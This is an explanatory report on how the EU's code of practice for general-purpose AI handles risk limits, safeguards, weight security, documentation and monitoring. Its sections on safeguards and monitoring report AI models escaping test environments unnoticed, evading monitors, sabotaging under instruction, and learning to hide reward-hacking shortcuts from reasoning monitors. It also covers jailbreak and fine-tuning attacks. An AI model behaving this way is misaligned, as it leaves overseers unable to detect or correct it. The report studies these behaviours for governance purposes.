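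CSET defends the Code by arguing that criteria fixed in advance stop providers from adjusting their tolerance to suit a particular release. The argument has some merit, because a company that set its tolerance at €75 million in January can't quietly accept €100 million in June, when a competitor has just launched a better model and its own is ready. It would have to change the Framework, record why, and show the AI Office the result.

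The more precise the criterion, the more this constrains a provider. A provider has little room to dispute a measured success rate of 9%. It has far more freedom with "severe scale" or OpenAI's "holistic judgment", because it can set the wording in advance and still decide what it means when applying it.

Companies also change their limits. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which many people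 had based important decisions.

Anthropic explains that if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The explanation is partly convincing, but it shows that a limit a company sets for itself is weakest under competitive pressure, when people most need it to hold. Anthropic's policy is voluntary. Under the Code, a company making a similar change would at least need a justification that satisfies Measure 4.1, and having less careful competitors would be a poor one.

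Another defence of letting companies set their own limits is that no public limit exists for the Code to adopt. Caputo and colleagues say that who sets the levels is an important political question, and that governments are currently leaving it to frontier companies. They suggest surveying the people affected, or inferring from people's existing choices how much risk they tolerate, but no government has settled on a method. The lack of a public limit was a good reason not to write a number into the Code in 2025, but it does not justify leaving the question with companies indefinitely.

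Company-by-company limits also don't cap the total. Ten providers could each stay within their own €75 million limit and together add as much as €750 million of harm a year, if different criminals used each model. No single provider is in a position to manage that total.

### Limits set by a regulator

Some of the pressure for outside limits comes from the industry. In its policy, Anthropic argues that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough, and that countries should align their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. In June 2026, it proposed that frontier developers answer to a government agency with authority to act on their test results (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the company has used such calls before to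 distinguish itself from competitors that lobby against oversight. Anthropic may therefore benefit from its proposal, which is a reason to look closely at the details but does not show that the proposal is wrong.

Under this approach, an agency would judge each company's argument. Caputo and colleagues want more standardisation, with tiers based on expected harm, so that regulators could compare companies and see the overall level of risk. The two ideas complement each other, since an agency could more easily reject a weak argument if it could point to a common standard.

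If the AI Office set a common limit, it would also have to specify the baseline, how to count attempts and what evidence is needed for safeguards. Otherwise, if the limit for cyber offence were €75 million, the provider in the example could meet it by counting a rival's model in the baseline, or by assuming that safeguards stop 65% of the added attacks after testing them only 20 times. For loss of control, where even the severity is hard to estimate, a number would be little more than a guess.

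Common capability tiers look more practical. The AI Office could choose a set of tests and a score above which every provider must show that its safeguards work, and update both as models improve. It could start with its guidance, which signatories must already follow when they interpret the Code. Companies might then do only what the tiers required, so the office would need to keep the tiers close to the frontier.

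Common limits would also require officials to say publicly how many additional attacks on hospitals they consider acceptable, which they have not had to do so far because they have left the limits to companies.

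## Safeguards in the model and protection against theft

In the hospital example, the provider could release its model only if its safeguards stopped at least 62.5% of the added attacks. Commitment 5 of the Code covers such safeguards, which limit what a model does and who can use it. Many of them stop working if someone steals the weights and runs the model on other computers, so Commitment 6 covers protection against theft.

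### What makes a safeguard appropriate

Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safeguards, which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for their purpose. A method meets this standard if it works for the risk in question, whether it is established or novel.

Safeguards must also be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", meaning they hold up when people try to defeat them. The Code mentions jailbreaking (wording requests so that a model gives help it should refuse) and fine-tuning attacks (further training that undoes the safety training). How robust the safeguards must be depends partly on how the provider releases the model, because a customer who uses it through the provider's servers can do far less to it than one who has the weights.

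Samwald and colleagues give eight examples of safeguards, none of them compulsory. Some, such as quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, are still largely a research goal. Four are more familiar:

| Safeguard | What it is good for | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model | The finished model answers expert questions that should be beyond it |
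| Refusal training | Turning down dangerous requests wherever the model runs | Red teams get harmful help, or ordinary users get refusals |
| Input and output filters | Catching what the model lets through | Investigators find dangerous exchanges that the filter missed, or false alarms pile up |
| Staged access | Keeping risky abilities to people the provider knows | A vetted customer misuses the model |

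Data filtering has the advantage that users can't extract knowledge the model never acquired. But a provider that discovers after training that the filter missed something can't easily fix it, and a capable model may infer some of the removed material from what it did learn. The provider therefore has to test the finished model, not just count the documents it removed. Filtering works better against biological weapons than against cyber offence, since finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Even in biology, filtering can damage useful abilities, and the Code encourages targeted methods that leave biomedical research intact.

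Refusal training is easier to adjust and test. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra's refusals without the filters it uses in production, so the results describe only one layer of protection. Half the prompts in its fixed tests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so they test whether the model can resist unfamiliar attacks. In another test, attackers adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in a set number of attempts. This is the right way to count, because attackers can keep trying. Even a model that refuses 99.9% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of refusing 1,000 in a row.

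Filters are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. A provider can update them in days without retraining the model. Their main weakness is that most of the requests they flag are harmless, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. The filter raises about 10,000 false alarms and 95 real ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A less sensitive filter would raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous requests.

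Staged access eases this problem, because the provider can be strict with strangers and more lenient with hospitals' own security teams. OpenAI began by offering Astra to selected customers, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. It also trained Astra so that OpenAI can make the model refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also treats trusted access as a safeguard in its own right.

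Most providers combine several layers of safeguards, and the protection these give together depends on whether they fail against the same attacks. Suppose refusal training fails against 5% of attacks and a filter fails against 10%. If the two fail independently, only 0.5% of attacks should get past both. If the attacks that defeat one tend to defeat the other, up to 5% could get through, ten times as many. The provider has to test the layers together to know which figure is closer.

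### Why open release removes some options

Once a provider publishes the weights, it can no longer filter requests, suspend accounts or watch for misuse on other people's computers. The effects of data filtering and refusal training stay with the model, but anyone who downloads it can train it further.

Suppose that in the hospital example refusal training alone stops 30% of the added attacks, and filters raise this to 80%. On the provider's own servers, the model adds €40 million of harm a year, which is within the €75 million limit. If people can download the model without the filters, it exceeds the limit, adding €140 million of harm a year, or the full €200 million if criminals also undo the refusal training.

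The Code's examples of staged access include holding back the weights at first, so that the provider can learn from how people use the hosted model. Measure 4.2 normally allows a provider to withdraw or recall a model whose risks turn out to be unacceptable, but the provider can't recall published weights once thousands of people have copied them.

An open-weight provider therefore needs a safety case that holds even if users remove every safeguard that can be removed. This is harder on open developers, because they have to show that the model itself can't do much harm, while a closed competitor can rely on its filters. But the extra burden reflects a real difference in risk, and the Code doesn't prohibit open release of a model that passes.

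### The attackers a provider must plan for

Commitment 6 covers theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. It applies until the provider publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them, so it also covers models that customers already use through the provider's servers.

The provider first sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers the provider intends to withstand. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and anyone else it expects to attack. The Code describes the outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. They start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the company.

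This description closely matches the third of five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, which the Code cites as guidance:

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 |
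| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The Code's minimum is thus about level 3, but a provider may need to go higher, because the Security Goal has to take account of what its models can do now and are likely to do later. A provider whose model can break into well-defended critical systems, for example, would struggle to argue that no government will try to steal it. A million euros is also a modest budget for stealing a model this valuable. The run of 10,000 chips for 23 days that just crosses the Act's compute threshold would cost about €11 million at an assumed €2 per chip-hour, and leading models cost far more.

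Companies' public statements don't correspond exactly to the levels on this scale. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced security measures aimed at criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but left sophisticated insiders out of scope, an exception the Code doesn't make. Google's 2025 framework recommended roughly level 2 for its CBRN and cyber thresholds, one level below the Code's minimum, and levels 3 and 4 for automated AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI reported stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of Astra and tighter access controls, but its account of these measures doesn't specify which attackers they are meant to stop. Readers can't tell from a list of measures whether a provider has met its Security Goal unless they also know the goal.

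### What the security measures are for

Appendix 4 lists the measures a provider takes to reach its goal. They serve five purposes:

| Purpose | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Keep outsiders off the network | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, rules on removable media, prompt software updates |
| Control every copy of the weights | A register of copies, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, encryption, restricted entry to data centres |
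| Limit access while the model is running | Approval for each person and program, rechecked at least every six months; security reviews of interfaces; limits on output rates |
| Guard against insiders | Background checks, staff training, isolation of models, checks for tampering with training data |
| Check that the protection works | Outside reviews, red-teaming, rewards for reporting bugs, integrity tests for staff, a security team that responds to alerts |

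Each measure has an objective, and a provider may replace the measure if it achieves the objective another way. The provider can also phase in the measures as its models become more capable.

A simple limit on output rates can slow the theft of a model. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in a little over an hour through a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second. A limit of one megabyte a second would extend this to more than four and a half days, long enough for a competent security team to notice.

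Some evaluations require deep access to a model, and each evaluator with that access adds to the risk of a leak. The Code therefore requires the provider to secure these evaluations. The provider may also run background checks on outside evaluators who could reach the weights, without this counting as a denial of adequate access.

### The model as an insider

The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. A model might copy its own weights out of secure storage or sabotage another model's training. This concern is no longer hypothetical, because models escaped from test environments in 2026.

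The main measure against it is isolation, for instance running the model inside a virtual machine that limits what it can access. Isolation has to cover models still being trained or tested as well as finished ones, since a provider knows least about a model's propensities before testing is complete. Anthropic reports that it has hardened the environments in which it trains and evaluates models.

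An alignment evaluation is the closest equivalent, for a model, to an employee background check. OpenAI now requires such an evaluation before its staff can use Astra-based models, followed by a period of restricted use. It also monitors these models whenever they use tools, and the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI paused work that didn't comply with the new safeguards.

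A recent test by the UK's AISI shows why isolation and monitoring both need to be strong. The institute asked models to break out of simulated isolated environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models, as the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions, so a better-built environment makes escape harder and attempts easier to notice.

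### The exemption for weaker models

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing it. A closed model can become exempt as soon as another company makes a stronger one available to download.

The exemption doesn't affect Commitment 5, and Article 55(1)(d) of the Act still requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk. The comparison also applies to individual versions of a model, so the public version might qualify for the exemption while a version without refusal training still needs protection.

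The meaning of "inferior" is unclear for a model that is worse than an open one at most tasks but better at virology. Since the Code's purpose is to reduce systemic risk, a provider should claim the exemption only if the open model matches or exceeds its own in every dangerous capability.

### When monitoring gets harder

A safeguard can weaken when the model behind it changes, even if the safeguard itself stays the same. The clearest recent example is monitoring of models' written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

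Reasoning is useful evidence because developers usually train models on whether the final answer is good, not on how the reasoning reads. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, the reasoning may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read the reasoning and raise an alarm.

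Monitoring models' reasoning has become less reliable. Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra followed them in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

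Monitors that saw only Astra's actions, however, did better than they had with Sol, though OpenAI doesn't regard all of that improvement as meaningful. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage a replica of its systems, a specialised monitor that saw both actions and reasoning caught nearly every attempt. But Astra could misbehave less often than Sol and still be no safer overall if it is harder to catch. If a monitor's detection rate falls from 90% to 80%, it misses twice as many attempts.

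A signatory in OpenAI's position would have to test its monitor again on the new model, Astra, because results from monitoring Sol's reasoning are weak evidence of how well the monitor works on Astra's. It would then have to reconsider its loss-of-control estimate, its safety margin, and any evaluation that relied on reasoning to rule out deliberate underperformance. If safeguards have become materially less effective, it must also review its Framework. The Code specifically mentions less legible reasoning as something the AI Office may need to know about.

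Providers must also consider how likely a safeguard is to weaken. AISI found that, without writing down any working, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The more a model can do without written working, the less its written reasoning reveals. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind AISI's findings, that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. A signatory could make such a limit more useful by putting a number on it in its Framework.

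Providers can also damage this safeguard themselves. Google studied a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised shortcuts in the model's written reasoning, meaning ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. According to Google's October report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

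These figures are worse when combined. For every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, the model left 112 unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, the model would take 1,260 by the end and leave about 459 unmentioned, roughly four times as many. Yet someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious terms would have concluded that the model was improving.

In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. An earlier OpenAI paper, which thezvi describes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, found much the same. Models whose reasoning was put under enough pressure learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

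Because of Google's result, a signatory has to check its own training for penalties that could have affected the model's reasoning, including unintended ones. If it finds any, it has to reassess every conclusion that depended on the reasoning accurately showing what the model was doing, including its estimate of how often the model cheats and the detection rate of its monitors. The Code requires providers to describe the limitations of their safeguards, and its example is training against bad behaviour in a way that makes later instances harder to spot. If the evidence is no longer in the reasoning, a more sensitive monitor won't find it there. The provider would need other evidence, such as the model's actions, or would have to treat the risk as higher than its tests suggest.

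## Documenting the decision and naming who is responsible

Under the Code, a provider that decides to go ahead with a model has to explain the decision in two documents. The Framework describes how the company handles systemic risk in any of its models (Commitment 1). The Model Report explains why a particular model's risks are acceptable (Commitment 7). In the hospital example, the €75 million limit and the reasons for choosing it belong in the Framework. The estimate that this model adds €40 million of harm a year, and the tests behind that estimate, belong in its Model Report.

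According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. These documents are the first evidence of this, so a provider that does careful work but records it poorly may still have trouble showing that it has complied.

### What the Framework contains

The Framework describes, at a high level, the processes the provider already uses and those it plans to introduce. Besides the acceptance criteria and risk tiers, it has to include:

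- the points at which the provider will run lighter tests, and why it chose them;
- the safeguards each tier will require;
- a forecast of when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far;
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to proceed, and by what process;
- who is responsible for what;
- how the company updates the Framework and approves the changes.

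The list of safeguards could be arranged by stage in the model's life, as in METR's example Framework. There, a developer needs security at RAND's level 3 before it trains a model that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. Before release, the developer must check the identity of customers who want the model's advanced abilities in those fields. It must also verify that thousands of hours of red-teaming can't produce a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough for the tier. The arrangement by stage is still worth copying, because an official can see which safeguards the company should have had by any given date.

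The item on governments has become more important since the drafters wrote it. If a signatory delays a release because the White House wants American authorities to test the model first, the signatory's Framework should describe how such requests affect its decisions.

### Forecasting the next tier

The forecast may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and providers may draw on forecasts they have made together. Providers must state the forecast's assumptions and uncertainties.

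Suppose a provider's last three models, released six months apart, got into 4%, 8% and 15% of its test networks, and its next tier begins at 50%. The rate has roughly doubled every six months. If that continues, the provider's models will reach 50% about ten months after the latest release. That would take about seven months if the rate doubles every four months instead, and about fourteen if it doubles every eight.

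The early end of the range matters most for planning, and a forecast with a single date would leave it out. If the next tier requires stronger security that takes nine months to build, the provider should start now, even if its central forecast puts that tier ten months away.

These forecasts can go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's cyber tiers seem to have. The AI Office can at least compare a company's old forecasts with what happened, and ask for a wider range or an earlier date if the company keeps being surprised.

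### What the Model Report contains

The Model Report begins by describing the model, including its architecture, its training and how it differs from the provider's other models. The provider describes how people use the model, including whether they use it to help develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The provider must also specify how it intends the model to behave, including the topics the model should refuse and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts.

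The provider then gives all the test results relevant to the model's systemic risks and explains how it ran and scored the tests. It must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. In the hospital example, the risk is €40 million a year with safeguards and €200 million a year for the fully elicited model, so a reader can see how much depends on the safeguards. The report also covers the provider's security measures, any available reports from the outside evaluators, and the provider's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

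Small and medium-sized companies may include less detail. A provider may cover several models in one report if it can't explain its work on one without referring to the others.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers still have considerable discretion over what they document and tell the AI Office. Their methods, baselines and formats differ, which makes the results hard to compare. GovAI also notes that evaluations have less consistently covered trusted access programmes, which give selected customers a less restricted model. On paper, the Code addresses that gap by requiring the Model Report to describe every version on the market or in use and how the versions differ in safeguards and risk, but it does not similarly address the differences in format.

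### The reasons for proceeding and when they would fail

The most important part of the report is the provider's detailed justification for calling the risks acceptable, including its safety margins (Measure 7.2). The provider must also describe how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

It then has to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Suppose the provider in the hospital example relies on its larger red-team test and uses the cautious figure, in which the safeguards stop 68% of the added successes and the model adds €64 million of harm a year. If only one assumption changes at a time, the harm passes the €75 million limit at these points:

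| Assumption | Value at the time of the decision | Limit exceeded when it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of added successes that the safeguards stop | 68% | Falls below 62.5% |
| Serious attempts on hospitals each year | 1,000 | Rises above about 1,170 |
| How often attackers find a way in, using the model without safeguards | 15% | Rises above about 16.7% |

Each assumption in the table is close to its limit, and the assumptions can change together. With 1,100 attempts a year and a 16% chance of finding a way in, no assumption has reached its limit, but the added harm is about €77 million. The provider should therefore list the total added harm as a condition too.

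The provider must update the report if one of the written conditions comes true, which gives it some incentive to keep them vague. "A significant change in the threat landscape" commits the provider to very little, whereas someone can check a specific number, such as 1,170 attempts. The AI Office would do well to look at this list of conditions first.

### What five samples can show

The provider must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples let a reader see what the model was asked to do and whether the scoring makes sense. For example, a transcript might show that the model stopped because its tools crashed, which is not a good reason to record a failure.

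Five transcripts are far too few to find rare behaviour. If a model cheated in 20 of 1,000 runs, five random transcripts would contain no cheating about 90% of the time. A reader would need about 140 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

The Code makes up for this in part. The provider must add any transcripts that materially help readers understand a risk, and must supply a sufficiently large random sample of transcripts if the AI Office asks for one. The first requirement depends on the provider noticing the cheating and choosing to include it, so an official who has doubts about a test should ask for the random sample, which doesn't depend on either.

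### A calendar for one model

Suppose a provider notifies the Commission on Monday 4 January 2027 that its model will cross the compute threshold, and releases the model seven weeks later. With no public holidays in between, the dates are:

| Day | Date | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 January 2027 | Notify the Commission |
| 28 | 1 February | Have the Framework confirmed |
| 35 | 8 February | Give the AI Office the Framework, if it confirmed it on day 28 |
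| 49 | 22 February | Release the model and give the AI Office the Model Report |
| 70 | 15 March | Give the AI Office the full Model Report, if it qualifies for a delay |
| 230 | 22 August | Update the Model Report, unless an exception applies |
| 414 | 22 February 2028 | Assess the Framework, if nothing has required this sooner |

The provider must confirm the Framework within four weeks of the notification (by day 28) and at least two weeks before release (by day 35), whichever is earlier. For a release before day 42, the pre-release deadline would come first. A provider releasing on day 35, for example, would need a confirmed Framework by day 21.

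Many providers will notify the Commission before training starts, months before release. Their deadline will then be set by the four-week limit, so they will have to set their criteria before they have a model to test. A provider that already has a confirmed Framework presumably meets the deadline on the day it notifies the Commission, although it may have to update the Framework for the new model.

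A document is "confirmed" once it has received the approvals the provider's own procedures require. The provider then has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. Later updates have no fixed date of their own, so a provider with a slow approval process could keep a finished draft from the AI Office for some time.

A provider can submit the Model Report as late as the day it puts the model on the market, so the AI Office has no guaranteed time to read it before release. The Code doesn't require the AI Office's approval either. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can take up to 15 business days longer, but it must send an interim report without delay. That report must give its reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique. The AI Office would then have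 the provider's reasons on release day but might wait three weeks for most of the evidence.

The AI Office's copy must be unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The Code makes no such exception for the Framework.

### Keeping both documents current

A provider has to update the Model Report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if a more capable model will reach the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. In the calendar, a provider planning to release a stronger model on 10 September 2027 could skip the August update. It would have to be confident of the date, because the Code doesn't provide for a delayed launch.

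The provider must make an update sooner after events such as a serious incident, a near miss involving a similar model, or the development of a better testing method that casts doubt on the original results. It then has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so. If the provider deliberately changes a model already on the market, for instance by giving it new tools, and the change materially undermines the justification, it must finish the assessment and the update before customers get the change.

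In its yearly review of the Framework, the provider checks whether its processes still suit its models and will suit those it expects over the next 12 months. It also checks whether it has followed its own rules, and records each time it didn't and why. If it might break them again, it must plan how to prevent this.

That record of broken rules could be the most revealing document a provider produces. But Measure 1.4 requires the provider to share only the Framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to ask for the review. Every update includes a changelog explaining what changed and why, so officials can at least see when the provider has relaxed a limit.

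### Four responsibilities

Commitment 8 requires a provider to decide who manages systemic risk and to describe the arrangement in its Framework. Companies can organise this in their own way, but the Code presumes that a provider meets Measure 8.1 if it makes appointments like these:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | What that person or body would do in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or an independent body | Asks whether €75 million is a defensible limit |
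| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Have the model tested, add safeguards and manage the response to incidents |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who runs neither, such as a chief risk officer | Checks the estimate and challenges weak evidence |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate | Tells the board whether the process is adequate |

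The head of research owns the risk because the people who create a risk are best placed to reduce it. They decide what data the model trains on and how much time there is for testing. But they also have the most to gain from an early release. In the hospital example, the safeguards stopped 16 of 20 attacks in the smaller red-team test, which seemed good enough until the provider allowed for chance. A head of research with a launch date to meet might accept that result, but a chief risk officer has less reason to and can insist on a test with 50 attacks. If one person held both jobs, nobody at that level would be responsible for objecting.

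The separation is a condition of the presumption, so a provider could try to show that another arrangement works as well, though a large company would find that hard to argue. Small and medium-sized companies need only give one executive the task of support and monitoring. The Code doesn't bar that person from also running research, and a company with few executives may have nobody else to give the task to.

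The arrangement resembles the "three lines of defence" that companies in other industries use. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests it for AI developers, with the research team, as the first line, reporting to the chief executive. The risk team would report to the board or its risk committee, and internal audit to the board or its audit committee. Under the Code, assurance goes to the board or another independent body, but the Code doesn't specify to whom the chief risk officer reports. A provider should probably follow the Profile here, because a risk officer who can reach the board only through the chief executive is in a weak position when the chief executive wants to release a model.

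### How the Commission reads Commitment 8

On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification. It examines each provision's wording, purpose and surrounding law, and draws comparisons with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It also provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1 and implementation priorities for the whole commitment.

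The report also applies two general principles of EU law. The first, *effet utile*, is that a provision should be read so that it has a real effect, so a company wouldn't meet Measure 8.1 by appointing a risk officer who has no staff or whose bonus depends on launching on time. The second, proportionality, limits what companies can be required to do, so it would be unreasonable to expect a full audit department from a company with 40 employees.

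Signatories must follow AI Office guidance. It is unclear whether a report built around a research question counts as such guidance, but a provider that departs from the Commission's own checklist should be ready to explain why.

The other two measures in Commitment 8 are about whether the appointed people can do their jobs. Under Measure 8.2, they must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. For example, a risk officer may need chips for testing that the research team would like to use for training, and the company's management bodies have to oversee how it divides them.

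Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture and lists possible signs of one. Some can be measured, such as whether staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Another is that the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. Retaliation includes bad performance reviews as well as dismissal. Although the Code lists this sign only as an example, duties under the EU's whistleblower directive still apply.

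### What the public gets to see

Under Measure 10.1, a provider keeps detailed records for the AI Office for at least ten years after a model's release. The records cover the model's architecture, its known integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safeguards. The provider must also keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods, though it need not gather these in one place until asked.

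A signatory publishes only summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

The Code's exemption for similarly safe models counts against a narrow reading of the measure, under which a provider could decide that the AI Office's copy is enough and publish nothing. The exemption would have little point if publication were optional for all other models. Publication also helps to reduce risk. Hospitals that learn how often a model gets into realistic networks have a reason to improve their defences, and outside researchers may spot a flaw in the test. If a model has serious capabilities, its provider would struggle to show that nobody outside the company and the AI Office needed to know about them.

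The Code asks for the summary of a Model Report to include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. It doesn't ask for the conditions under which the provider's reasons would fail, or for the sample transcripts, so even a detailed summary can leave these out.

According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, a group of members of the European Parliament behind the Act, including Brando Benifei, alleged that the Commission had allowed provisions on public transparency to be removed from the code at the last minute. Benifei welcomed other parts of the code and argued that since providers had won important concessions, they had no excuse for not following it.

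### What signatories published in 2026

The largest signatories publish a good deal, but in different forms:

| Company | Company-wide documents | Documents on models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework and Preparedness Framework | System cards |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework | System cards and separate risk reports |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | A safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon |

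OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both the Code and a Californian law. The Framework closely follows the Code's structure, with sections on risk tiers, model reporting, responsibility, outside experts and the assessment of the Framework itself. OpenAI keeps practices that go beyond the law in its older Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, gives a more general account. It mentions testing before release, system cards, outside red-teamers, and the Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI wants its models to behave. These correspond to parts of a Model Report. But the account doesn't go through the ten commitments, and it refers readers to the two frameworks for details of risk assessment, security and incident response. It is weak evidence that OpenAI complies, though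 it helps readers find OpenAI's documents.

Anthropic presents its argument about risk in a risk report, separate from the system card that describes the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a redacted risk report from August 2026 and earlier reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. A risk report comes closer than a system card to the Code's idea of reasons for proceeding, because its main purpose is to argue how large the risk is. The redactions are compatible with the Code as long as the AI Office receives everything the Code requires unredacted.

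The frameworks that companies publish may differ from the versions the AI Office receives. For example, OpenAI's public framework has no tier for manipulation, and an outsider can't tell whether the full version has one. The AI Office can, and if the tier is there, it can ask why OpenAI left it out of the public summary.

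## Monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents

A Model Report describes a model as its provider understood it at release. Customers then use the model in ways that no test covered. A behaviour that occurs once in a million uses has a 0.3% chance of appearing in 3,000 test runs, but at ten million uses a day it will occur about ten times daily. Measure 3.5 of the Code therefore requires a provider to keep gathering evidence on each systemic risk for as long as it offers the model. Under Commitment 9, the provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office.

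### What a provider has to watch for

The provider uses this evidence to decide whether the risks could have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. In the hospital example, the provider's justification would fail if serious attempts on hospitals rose above about 1,170 a year. If hospitals recorded 330 attempts in the first three months after release, a yearly rate of 1,320, the provider would have to reassess the risk and update its Model Report. It would miss this rise if it monitored only its own users, because its logs don't show what criminals do with other tools.

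The Code of Practice lists 11 monitoring methods that a provider must consider, though it need not use them all. Some rely on reports from other people, through feedback forms, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for finding bugs. Others require the provider to look for problems itself, for instance by searching known malware and public forums for signs of misuse. The provider can also monitor things that outsiders can't see, such as a model's hidden reasoning. A provider that builds its own products on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must monitor the model inside those products too.

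The provider of an open-weight model can't see what happens on other people's computers, so it has to rely more on forums, software repositories and reports from users. Under the Code, monitoring ends when the provider stops offering the model. That makes sense for a hosted model, which people can no longer use, but copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation, so the duty to monitor could end while the risk continues.

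### Free access for outside researchers

After release, a provider must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the model, in addition to any outside testing it arranged beforehand. For each systemic risk, the evaluators get the most capable version on the market, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning the two versions produce.

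The Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate. The provider must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. It may give fewer people access to the version with the fewest safeguards, or impose stricter security requirements on those who get it. That seems reasonable, since criminals would also want that version.

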